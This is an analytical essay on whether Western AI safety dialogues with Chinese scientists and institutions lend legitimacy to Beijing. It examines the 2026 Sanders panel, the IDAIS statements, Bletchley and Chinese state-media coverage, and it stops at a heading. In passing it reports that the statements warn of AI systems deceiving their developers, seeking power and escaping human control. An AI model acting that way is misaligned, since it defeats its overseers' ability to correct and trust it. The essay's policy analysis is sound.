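# Does AI safety engagement legitimize rival governments and surveillance-linked institutions?

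## What is the objection, and whom does it concern?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so safety researchers often deal with colleagues in the rival country. They sign joint statements, speak at conferences that the Chinese government backs, and accept Chinese universities and laboratories as partners. They argue that an AI system nobody can control would endanger people everywhere, whichever country built it. Critics object that these contacts lend respectability to a repressive government and to institutions that do surveillance or military work for it.

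A public discussion at the Capitol in Washington on 29 April 2026 brought the objection into the news. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, hosted the event, which asked whether AI threatens human survival. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, took part. Xue Lan, a longtime science policy scholar and professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined online from China. The panel was livestreamed and ran for about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Sanders introduced Xue as chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance and Zeng as a member of it.

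All four agreed that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, was not exaggerating. Krueger put the risk above 50 per cent if nobody acts. Zeng said that no one yet has scientific evidence of a way to keep superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safe, and he doubted that a perfectly safe AI is possible even in principle. Xue called international efforts to govern AI fragmented. He rejected the idea that the two countries are in a race and proposed "safe zones" for cooperation despite the rivalry. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) highlighted the phrase "safe zones".

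Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a transcript of an exchange that bears directly on respectability. Sanders asked Xue what China does to regulate AI, and Xue described a system of several layers, built up by trial and correction, with some weaknesses but balanced overall. Sanders then asked about children's mental health, and Xue said that China regulates online information to keep it safe for children and for "social safety". Anyone worried about Chinese censorship would have had a follow-up question, but Sanders thanked Xue and turned to Tegmark.

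### What the critics said

Much of the criticism came before anyone on the panel had spoken, so it was aimed at the invitation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and argued in the same post that the real danger was letting any other country set the global standard (Responsible Statecraft, *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*). In a post reported by Fox News, Republican congressman Pat Harrigan said Sanders wanted to hand China "a seat at the table", days after Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy and noted that Xue and Zeng had argued for a role for the United Nations.

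These are complaints about foreign influence on American rules. They would stand even if nobody anywhere came to think better of the Chinese government.

Critics also had other complaints. Sanders had a bill before Congress to halt the building of new AI data centres, and many critics were really attacking the bill because they thought it would give China the lead. Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* discussed the panel alongside a series of Chinese state-media items blaming data centres for American electricity prices. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* went further and suggested that Beijing was orchestrating the campaign against data centres through Sanders.

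The evidence for that is thin. Rosen's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (2026) cites an OpenAI report on people in China who used the company's models to generate posts against data centres. But OpenAI found no sign that the posts had spread meaningfully beyond the operation itself. Rosen, who is critical of the panel, also describes politicians like Sanders as helping Beijing unwittingly.

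Fox's *McCormick Calls Sanders AI Cooperation With China Crazy* summarised Senator Dave McCormick's worry as espionage and the theft of technology. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security. Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat Over AI Panel* tied the remark to the event, but the words Crooks and Liars (2026) quoted are about Sanders's own politics, namely an old visit to the Soviet Union and an alleged embrace of Chinese communism.

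Legitimacy hardly came up by name. The plainest statement appeared two weeks later, in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026). Joe Grogan, a domestic policy adviser to President Trump in 2019 and 2020, wrote that the two guests' presence "served to legitimize China's AI playbook". He said that many people had been quick to point this out, but he named none of them and did not say in whose eyes the playbook had gained legitimacy. Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* quoted a column that raised a related worry by recalling Henry Wallace, Franklin Roosevelt's former vice president, whom the Soviets had fooled into thinking well of them. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries" in discussing them. His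 short quotation does not make clear whether he was concerned about influence, image or the association itself.

Sanders answered that Trump himself was about to visit Beijing. If the president could sit down with Xi Jinping, he told reporters, leading American scientists could sit down with leading Chinese ones (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). This is a good reply to someone who thinks that any meeting flatters Beijing, since a state visit surely gives a government more standing than a video link to a room in the Capitol. It is a weaker reply to Bessent, who had objected to foreigners advising on American rules and had compared the invitation to taking economic advice from Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president. Sanders responded to that objection on CNN (2026), saying that nobody was asking the Chinese to help run the economy. He wanted scientists with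 the same fear to start talking, and he cited the arms treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev.

### Unofficial dialogues and official talks

Most contact of this kind happens out of public view. A track II dialogue is an unofficial meeting of experts from rival states who speak for themselves, not for their governments. Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, coined the term in 1981 to distinguish such meetings from track I, or official diplomacy. They appeal to participants, who can try out an idea without committing anyone, then take it to people at home who can act on it. The Sanders panel also had unofficial speakers, but it otherwise had little in common with a track II dialogue, because a sitting senator chaired it and anyone could watch.

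The best-known dialogue series on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, runs the series. Each of the first four meetings ended in a joint statement.

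- Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023. Bengio, Yao, Russell, Tegmark and Zeng were among the signatories. They called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance.
- Beijing, March 2024. Hinton and Xue joined the signatories, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Zhang Peng, head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The statement proposed red lines: no AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks.
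- Venice, September 2024. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed alongside the scientists. The statement described AI safety as a "global public good" and asked for emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and research on how to verify both.
- Shanghai, July 2025. Hinton, Yao, Russell, Xue and Fu took part, with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory as a partner. The statement warned that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' control, and it asked for red lines that outsiders can verify.

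Three of the four scientists on Sanders's panel had already signed IDAIS statements, so criticism of the panel also applies to the IDAIS series. The series is "unofficial," but after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials, and Xue and Zeng hold advisory posts in the system those officials run. This doesn't make them government spokesmen, but a foreign scientist who signs beside them is dealing with people their government has chosen to listen to. Critics dislike that connection, though it is also a reason to talk to them.

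Governments had also begun to talk. Biden administration officials met their Chinese counterparts on AI once, in Geneva in May 2024. The 2026 talks started at the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, two weeks after the panel. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent had announced the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful models from criminals and other non-state actors. Bessent added that China was interested because the United States was ahead.

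In September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first AI dialogue. The rivalry continued alongside the talks. In June, between the two rounds, Bessent was still saying that America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

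The panel probably did not bring about the talks, since Sanders told CNN two days beforehand that the presidents would discuss AI safety. But the talks do clarify Bessent's objection in April, which was to who was talking and from what position. He could hardly have believed then that every such conversation does harm by raising China's standing, because he negotiated with Beijing on AI guardrails in May.

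### The lists, and what "surveillance-linked" means

Arguments about a particular institution often depend on whether it is "on a list". Three American lists matter, and they have different effects.

| List | Who keeps it | What puts a body on it | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce Department (Bureau of Industry and Security) | Specific facts that give officials reasonable cause to believe the body acts, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy | Supplying it with US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence |
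| SDN list (Specially Designated Nationals) | Treasury Department (Office of Foreign Assets Control) | Meeting the terms of a sanctions programme, for instance on terrorism, weapons proliferation or serious human-rights abuse | Nearly all dealings by US persons; the Treasury also freezes property within US reach |
| Chinese military companies (section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021) | The Pentagon | Operating in the United States with ties to China's armed forces, or contributing to its defence industry through "military-civil fusion" | Direct Pentagon contracts, since June 2026; no general ban on private dealings |

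An American scientist may lawfully sign a statement with an employee of a laboratory on the Entity List. The scientist may also discuss published research with that employee, because export controls do not cover published work, but sharing unpublished technical know-how can break the law. The SDN list is far stricter, since even an unpaid service to a listed body can be an offence. The 1260H list does not directly restrict scientists, though it harms the reputation of listed companies.

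The Commerce Department adds some organizations to the Entity List over surveillance and some for military reasons. In October 2019 it added the camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition firm SenseTime over the monitoring of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence over military concerns.

An institution is "surveillance-linked" if it builds, supplies or researches systems that a state uses to monitor people, whether or not the institution is listed. Hikvision, which sells cameras to police forces, is the clear case. The link is weaker for laboratories whose work on recognising faces or tracking crowds has civilian uses but is also used by the police. It is weakest for a large university that has one joint laboratory with a supplier like Hikvision and where nearly all staff work on something else. Because the term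 covers all of these, an argument that is persuasive about a police contractor may be weak when applied to the university.

It also covers only part of what critics allege. Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, wrote that Tsinghua works closely with the Chinese military and has links to cyber-espionage against the United States. Those allegations are serious, but they concern military ties and espionage rather than the policing of China's own population. Stoll also reported that Zeng himself argues AI is driving mass surveillance.

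### Two objections in one

The complaint about respectability contains two claims. The first is that engagement helps a government's image. Grogan makes this claim, and a critic could support it by noting that Xue's own institute described the panel as a "joint warning" issued on Capitol Hill (Tsinghua University’s Institute for AI International Governance (2026)). This is a claim about effects, and it holds only if someone notices the meeting, thinks better of the Chinese government because of it, and that better opinion does some harm. Surveys and experiments can in principle test each of these steps.

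The other claim is that engagement is wrong because of whom one works with. Stoll's remarks about Tsinghua suggest this view, as does Rosen's complaint that Sanders was taking lessons in AI ethics from one of the world's worst abusers of human rights. This claim doesn't depend on how others see the engagement, so no opinion poll could settle it. It concerns institutions and individual scientists at least as much as governments.

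If an American researcher spends two days in a closed meeting with engineers from a police supplier, and the press never reports it, a critic who cares only about Beijing's image has little reason to object. A critic who thinks the partnership itself is wrong would object just as strongly as if the meeting had been on television.

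## What kinds of legitimacy could engagement confer?

When Grogan wrote that the Sanders panel served to "legitimize" China's AI playbook, he could have meant that it made the playbook worthy of respect, or that it led people to respect it. Political theorists call a government legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) define the terms this way in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, and add that people who argue over whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate are usually arguing about whether it has that right, not whether people believe it does.

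For the AI dispute, sociological legitimacy has to include a slightly wider range of beliefs. Hinton's signature is unlikely to persuade anyone that the Communist Party ought to govern China, but it might persuade someone that a Chinese ministry or laboratory is a proper partner, and that belief also counts here. Legitimation is any act or process that increases such legitimacy with some audience.

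Engagement can't confer normative legitimacy, at least not directly. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an international body gains no legitimacy from the consent of states that systematically violate their citizens' rights, because those states have none to transfer. A similar argument applies to foreign scientists, who have no right to rule China and so can't transfer one to its government. A joint statement on AI could affect that government's normative legitimacy only by changing how the government treats people.

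Buchanan and Keohane offer a test that critics could apply to a single institution. The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, though it need not be fully just. A company that keeps equipping a system of mass detention would probably fail. An institution that fails does not deserve support, but critics would still have to show that talking to its engineers about AI safety is a form of support.

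### Belief, and what belief rests on

The sociological idea of legitimacy comes from Max Weber, who held that a system of authority rests on its subjects' belief in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber thought people believe in such a system because it is old, because they have faith in its leaders, or because they trust its legality.

In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) calls Weber's influence on the study of legitimacy "an almost unqualified disaster". He argues that if legitimacy were only belief, rulers could manufacture it with good publicity, and we would have to blame the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 on poor publicity. In his own account, power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, that beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and that the ruled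 have shown their consent publicly, for example by voting or swearing an oath.

If Beetham is right, a photograph with a Turing Award winner will do little for a government whose conduct offends what its people already believe, though it may help where people value scientific prestige and the government can plausibly claim to deliver it. Beetham also says that public acts of consent count whatever the reasons behind them, and that rulers use them, often with ceremony, to impress third parties. Foreign scientists are not Beijing's subjects, so their signatures are not consent in his sense. But a government can display them in much the same way, even if the scientists signed purely out of fear of runaway AI and not out of admiration for the government.

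Political scientists who study autocracies have explained why a government would want that photograph. Johannes Gerschewski treats legitimation as one of three supports of autocratic rule, along with repression and co-opting powerful people. Alexander Dukalskis has studied how autocracies manage their image abroad, partly to protect their rule at home.

### Recognition and endorsement

Defenders of engagement often reply that they are dealing with Beijing, not approving of it. This reply distinguishes recognition, which means treating someone as a party one must deal with, from endorsement, which means expressing approval of a party, its conduct or its policy. A negotiator who talks to a hostage-taker recognises him without endorsing anything he has done.

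International lawyers use "recognition" more narrowly, for the act by which governments accept a territory as a state. Naticchia (2005), in *Recognizing States and Governments*, points out that this confers powers, including the right to make treaties and a right against interference. Scientists can't confer any of these, and China already has them. But the question of when to grant recognition is close to the question of when to engage with rival governments on AI safety. On one view, only governments that meet a minimum standard of justice should be recognised, since recognising an unjust one makes us accomplices. Naticchia defends the pragmatic view that we should recognise whichever governments we need to bring about peace and justice. He notes that in 2004 only 2,574 of the 14,020 African peacekeepers serving with the United Nations came from countries that met even a weak standard of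 justice. The Belfer Center has observed that governments follow neither rule consistently.

The distinction between recognition and endorsement is useful, but it is a weaker defense of engagement than its defenders might hope. It describes what the scientist means, while legitimacy depends on how an audience interprets the engagement. Recognition alone can legitimate, because being someone whom others must deal with is a form of standing. A scientist can fairly say that recognition gives the other side less support for a claim to legitimacy than praise would.

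### Who gains standing, and with whom

"Legitimizing China" could mean conferring legitimacy on the government, its AI programme, its way of governing AI, its claim to help write international rules, or a single institution. The audience might be the Chinese public, people abroad, other governments or fellow scientists. Some combinations hardly matter (few Chinese citizens will change their minds about a laboratory's peer-reviewed work), but the following ones do.

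| What gains standing | With whom | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| The government | The Chinese public | Viewers see Western ministers on stage with a Chinese vice minister and conclude that the world respects Beijing |
| The government | Foreign publics | An American watching the Sanders panel hears nobody challenge Xue on censorship and thinks better of Beijing |
| Its AI programme | Other governments | A health ministry buys a Chinese model because its maker signed a safety statement beside Hinton |
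| Its model of AI governance | Other governments | Officials drafting a law copy China's content controls, believing that Western experts approve of them |
| One institution | Scientific peers | A researcher joins a project with a surveillance-linked laboratory because famous colleagues already work there |
| Its claim to help write the rules | Other governments | States accept China as a founding member of a body that sets tests for AI |

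The last row differs from the others because many supporters of engagement want that outcome. They think rules for advanced AI will not work unless China helps to write them. A critic has to explain why this would be harmful, whereas few people need persuading that helping a police supplier recruit is bad.

The rows can also be hard to separate in practice. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes a network that China presented as its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. The network says it represents China in dialogue with them, and its eight members include Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which went on the Entity List later that year. A foreign government that accepts the network as a partner supports China's claim to a seat and lends some standing to all eight members. Governments had avoided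 this in November 2024, when the international network of safety institutes first met in San Francisco. China was not among the ten founding members, but individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings.

### The legitimation argument

The critics rarely spell out their reasoning. Put in full, the legitimation argument has five premises.

1. Taking part sends a signal of acceptance.
2. The state or institution picks the signal up and broadcasts it.
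3. Some audience comes to think better of the state or institution as a result.
4. That change of opinion does harm.
5. The harm exceeds the gains of engagement, and better terms could not remove it.

Evidence for the first premise would show how observers interpret the act. Joining a meeting that nearly every country attends may signal very little, while going to a ceremony that others have boycotted signals a lot. For the second premise, researchers can check whether state media, official summaries and company brochures portray the foreigner as approving of the host or only as attending.

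The third premise is the one critics most often take for granted. Heavy coverage doesn't show that anyone was persuaded. Showing that requires comparing people who saw the coverage with similar people who did not, as experiments on outside endorsement try to do.

The fourth requires the better opinion to change something. For example, a government might come under less pressure over its prisons, or a city abroad might buy an institution's monitoring system. To check, one would look for the decision and ask the people who made it what influenced them. The fifth requires an estimate of what engagement achieves and a reason to think that less drastic remedies, such as refusing the photograph or changing the venue, would fail. Without that reason, the argument supports changing the terms of engagement rather than ending it.

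Since all five premises must hold, moderate doubts about each add up quickly. If someone gives each premise a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵). These figures are only an illustration. A critic can fairly reply that a small chance of a grave harm is reason enough for caution, but then has to say how grave the harm is.

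Even when each premise sounds true, the argument also fails if the audience that receives the signal isn't one whose opinion leads to the harm. For example, state television may broadcast a visit to the Chinese public, while the feared harm is that a government in Africa or Latin America buys Chinese surveillance equipment. The broadcast contributes to that harm only if it reaches that government or changes something else that reaches it.

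### The Bletchley invitation

Britain had a dispute similar to the Sanders one in 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, said that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it excluded a leading AI nation, HuffPost UK reported. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, asked him in a letter to withdraw the invitation.

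*Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports Truss's objections. She wrote that the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions and saw AI as a means of control. She argued that the concerns that led Britain to remove Huawei from its 5G networks should have applied to the invitation too, and that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said that engaging with China "only makes us look weak".

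Little of this criticism makes the legitimation argument. The objection about Huawei concerned security. Truss's prediction that China would not comply bears on the fifth premise, since it lowers the expected gain, and Duncan Smith was worried about Britain's image rather than China's. Truss's remark about oppression could be the start of a legitimation argument, or it could be a complaint about whom Britain was associating with. In the reported objections, neither of them named an audience that would come to think better of Beijing. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who wanted a tougher line on China but broadly welcomed the invitation, came closer to naming one when he predicted that open and closed approaches to AI would compete for "countries in the middle", such as India.

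Sunak's defence of engaging China was about recognition, and neither he nor his representative on AI, Matt Clifford, had to praise the Chinese government to make the case. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said there could be no serious strategy "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". PoliticsHome reported that Clifford wrote that the conversation had to include countries "with whom we have profound differences".

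China evidently cared about its place at the summit. In an editorial headline six weeks beforehand, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), China Daily treated anything less than a full role as a slight. On the first day, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, shared the stage with the American commerce secretary, and Global Times published the photograph in *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023). Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reports that Wu asserted in his speech every nation's right to develop AI, an allusion to American limits on chip exports. The Chinese delegation also asked that developing countries have more say in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*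 (2023). This is decent evidence for the first two premises, and Beijing was mostly promoting its claim to help write the rules.

Britain treated Wu differently on the second day. He attended a meeting of ministers, but Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants, and he was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. The Japan Times (2023) reported that his ministry disclosed his attendance the next day. Britain never explained the arrangement, and protocol may have played a part, since Wu was junior to most of the others there. The result was close to recognition without endorsement. It also shows the limits of a host's control, because Britain could keep Wu out of the photograph but could not stop Beijing from announcing his attendance.

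Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the resulting declaration. In his closing statement, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that some people had opposed inviting China, that others had thought an agreement impossible, and that "both were wrong". China's signature proved only the second group wrong. Truss had predicted that China would not honour what it signed, and it was too early to test that. Sihao Huang, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China's use of computer vision for domestic surveillance perhaps ran counter to the values in many agreements it had signed.

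The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later judged the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct", citing the range of countries that signed. That seems right about the benefits. As for the harm, the third premise still lacks evidence, since press photographs don't show whether anyone's opinion changed. Other governments, at least, do not seem to have been swayed, since China was still outside the network of safety institutes a year after Bletchley.

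### Three invented cases

The legitimation argument is weak when a meeting is private, but it still has some force. Suppose that ten Western and Chinese researchers meet for two days in Singapore without issuing a statement or telling reporters. The meeting sends no public signal, which is the first step in the argument, but the director of a Chinese laboratory can still gain funding or influence by telling the ministry that famous foreigners came. Bletchley is also a reason to allow for the other side announcing the meeting later. Any objection to the partnership itself is about complicity rather than legitimacy.

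Suppose a group of Western scientists signs a public text with colleagues from a surveillance-linked institute, and the text condemns mass surveillance by name. Nobody could honestly read it as endorsing surveillance, though state media might omit the condemnation or ignore the text. I think many critics would say the greater risk comes from the institute's own signature. If the institute keeps supplying the police, it can still show foreign partners a document that suggests it respects privacy. The passage that protects the Western signatories from the charge of endorsing surveillance would then give the institute a false credential. Unlike a general statement of values, a promise that outsiders can check would reduce that risk.

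The last case is a keynote at a state-backed conference, with the speaker on stage beside the country's leader. The host chooses the cameras and the seating, and most viewers will see a few seconds of film without hearing the speech, so even a critical speech may produce a flattering picture. The first two premises are very likely true, and better terms are easy to imagine, since the speaker could give the same talk in a technical session. To justify the stage, the speaker would need to expect something the technical session could not provide, such as a private conversation in which the leader might change course.

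### What writers on track II and science diplomacy advise

For decades, people who run unofficial peace talks have had to decide whether to invite those responsible for atrocities. *On the Ethics of Inclusion of Human Rights Abusers in Track Two* (Galipeau, 2022) reviews their debate. The main argument for inviting abusers is that in a long conflict they can often make or block a settlement, and that excluding them gives them a reason to wreck it.

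The drawbacks are also well known. Fabienne Hara found that in Burundi in the 1990s, where many official and private mediators competed to help, local parties played them off against one another "to gain maximum legitimacy". Galipeau describes two forms of this. A party may attend talks only to look as if it wants peace, or it may go "forum-shopping" for the talks that best suit its agenda. Both could happen in AI safety, where a government can choose among several dialogues and may prefer the least demanding one.

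The remedies in this literature are mostly about honesty. Larissa Fast, Reina Neufeldt and Lisa Schirch say that organisers should answer to the people who fund and send them, to the communities affected, and to the wider world. Galipeau applies this to abusers, arguing that organisers who invite them are telling their funders that they expect something valuable enough to outweigh the legitimation. This is the comparison in the fifth premise, with the burden of proof on the organisers. Peter Jones, a Canadian scholar of track II, asks organisers to state how impartial they are towards each side and, separately, towards what each side has done. He accepts that such talks often need secrecy, but thinks the public should eventually be able to scrutinise their results.

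None of these writers gives a general rule. Laurie Nathan, who studies mediation, weighs the harm of sharing power with "villains" against the harm of a longer war, and calls villainy a social construct that outsiders disagree about. At the 1995 Dayton talks on Bosnia, the mediators excluded people under indictment for war crimes, but Slobodan Milošević led the Yugoslav delegation. Galipeau concludes that whether to include abusers depends on the conflict and on the organisers' own moral views.

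Krasnyak (2019), writing on science diplomacy, concedes that cooperation "may empower non-liberal regimes" and that the dangers could be tremendous. She favours it anyway, partly because she thinks individual scientists are not responsible for their country's politics. She doesn't explain how cooperation would empower these regimes, so her warning has the same gap as Grogan's.

The peace literature applies only partly to AI. Xue and Zeng advise a government that commits abuses, which is very different from ordering them. And mediators invite abusers in the hope of ending the violence they take part in, whereas an AI safety dialogue has a different purpose. The people whom Chinese police systems monitor have no part in that dialogue, and even complete success on runaway AI might leave their situation unchanged.

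## How have Chinese state media and officials used safety statements and visiting scientists?

The second premise of the legitimation argument is that the state or institution publicizes the signal. This is the easiest premise to check because publicity leaves a record. Events in Shanghai in July 2025 offer a good test. The IDAIS scientists met there from 22 to 25 July and signed their fourth joint statement. On 26 July the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event backed by the Chinese government, opened in the same city, and several of the signatories spoke at it. Within a week, Chinese editors had both a statement signed by famous foreigners and those foreigners' visit to publicize.

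### What the scientists asked for

The organisers' own account, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists three demands. Developers of advanced models should have to show that their models are safe, through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. Countries should agree on verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Researchers should build systems that are safe by design instead of adding safety afterwards.

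The statement was more urgent in tone than earlier IDAIS statements. Those had placed most of the danger in the future, while this one treated some of it as already present, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety group Concordia AI. The 32 signatories included Concordia AI's chief executive and two employees of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that advises on AI policy and helps set standards.

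Mandatory safety testing, one of the demands, would bind Chinese companies as much as American ones. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Concordia AI finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the past year. An international body that verified red lines would have to verify them in China too.

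### Coverage of the statement

The Chinese-language website of Global Times, a national state outlet, did report the statement. In *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, Gu (2025) did not soften the statement's warnings that AI may soon surpass human intelligence, that existing systems have deceived their developers, and that a more capable system might escape human control or fall into criminal hands, with catastrophic results. Gu also mentioned the 2024 Beijing statement and compared the restraints it urged on the industry to the spell that tightens the Monkey King's headband in a classic Chinese novel.

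But Gu left out all three demands. Gu reported that eminent scientists were worried and wanted governments and researchers to keep AI under control, but not that they wanted outsiders to verify this. Gu also didn't mention Xi Jinping, any government initiative or the premier, so the article didn't present the signatories as backing official policy.

Gu's article may have omitted the demands because it was short and gave its space to the famous names. Censorship seems less likely, since the commercial portal NetEase carried an account that set out the proposed measures, including third-party assessments of models before release.

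Business and technology outlets, including Yicai Global in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* and TMTPost, mostly gave the signing a sentence in stories about Hinton. In an interview with Andrew Yao, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Jin (2025) wrote that the scientists had formulated the statement during WAIC. They had finished the day before it opened, so this small mistake credits the conference with a document it didn't produce. Jin also reported Yao's view that Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for governing AI safely. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* tied the signing more closely to governments, presenting it as a sign that policymakers and scientists were beginning to coordinate.

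Xinhua, People's Daily, China Daily and the Global Times editorial page all published substantial pieces about the conference that never mention the statement. One of them, China Daily's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025), reported that experts from home and abroad had "reached a consensus" on governing AI. The phrase referred to a general agreement that countries should coordinate, not to the statement, which Chinese outlets were calling the Shanghai Consensus.

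This counts against the second premise, at least for joint statements, but it isn't conclusive. A search of full archives and of television, including the state's international channel CGTN, might turn up more reports. A closed meeting was also likely to get less attention than a conference that the premier opened. Still, three Turing Award winners had signed a text in Shanghai, and state media could easily have publicized it more.

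### Coverage of the visitors

The scientists got far more attention than their statement, and this kind of publicity hardly depends on what they said. China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) counted 12 winners of prestigious prizes among the guests. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *What can we learn from AI empowerment* (2025), published on its website, is a set of photographs of Hinton, Yao, Bengio and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie with a short text about their "valuable insights".

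When state media did report what the visiting scientists said, they often did so fairly. Most outlets repeated Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub, a charming pet that becomes dangerous when it grows up. China Daily also reported his less convenient remark that he didn't expect countries to always cooperate against dangerous uses of AI, though he did expect them to cooperate on keeping it under human control.

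The placement of the quotations helped the government. Xinhua's *Bridging global intelligence divide* (2025), a feature about "China's solutions", places Hinton under the subheading "Mobilizing global wisdom", where he argues that no single nation can deal with the risks alone. A few paragraphs later, it turns to the action plan for global AI governance that the conference had just released. *共同推进人工智能发展和治理* (Cui, Shen and Chen, 2025), a People's Daily report, quotes Hinton on the need for worldwide cooperation and then describes China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. It adds that unnamed "guests" at the conference believed the proposal had given AI governance new vitality.

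Hinton calls for cooperation and the Chinese government offers an organisation for it, so readers connect the two without anyone misquoting him. His own suggestion, as Yicai Global reported it, was that each country should do its own research on making AI benevolent and share the results with everyone. That arrangement is looser than the government's and doesn't require a headquarters in Shanghai.

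*Building global solidarity to advance AI for good* (He, 2025), a People's Daily commentary, may have misrepresented Bengio. It credited him with the view that AI products should be global public goods, and used this to support a governance initiative that Xi had proposed. But the Venice statement, which Bengio signed in 2024, applied that phrase to AI safety. Safety is a public good in the sense that everyone benefits when someone prevents a disaster, whereas treating AI products as public goods means spreading the technology more widely. Premier Li Qiang had argued for wider access at the conference when he called for AI to be an international public good. Bengio also gave a keynote there and may have used the phrase more broadly than he had in Venice. If he didn't, the commentary turned a call for caution into an argument for sharing Chinese technology.

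State media also used visitors against Washington, which had published its own AI plan days earlier. A Global Times editorial, *社评:“同球共济”为AI治理提供中国方案* (2025), advised American politicians to listen to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said in Shanghai that the two countries should work together to keep the world stable. SHIO's *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (2025), a China Daily column republished by the Shanghai authorities, went further. In it, Harvey Dzodin, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, contrasted the Chinese and American plans and wrote that it was clear to him which one Hinton thought was urgently needed. He did not quote Hinton comparing the plans, and his evidence was Hinton's general warning about AI and his choice of this conference for his first trip to China.

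Dzodin's column comes closest to what the critics fear, since it treats attendance as endorsement and names the policy endorsed, but it is only one opinion piece. More often, state media do something milder, quoting foreigners who say something true or harmless and placing the quotes close to a policy they haven't discussed. Foreigners are useful for this because readers expect Chinese officials to praise Chinese policy, whereas a Canadian Nobel laureate has no obvious reason to. As Dukalskis's work would lead one to expect, state media do this both for foreigners, as in Xinhua's English feature, and for readers at home, as in the People's Daily report. A year later, Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) again reported "positive responses" from foreign companies and experts, this time to a speech by Xi.

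### What the official readouts attribute to Hinton and Sutton

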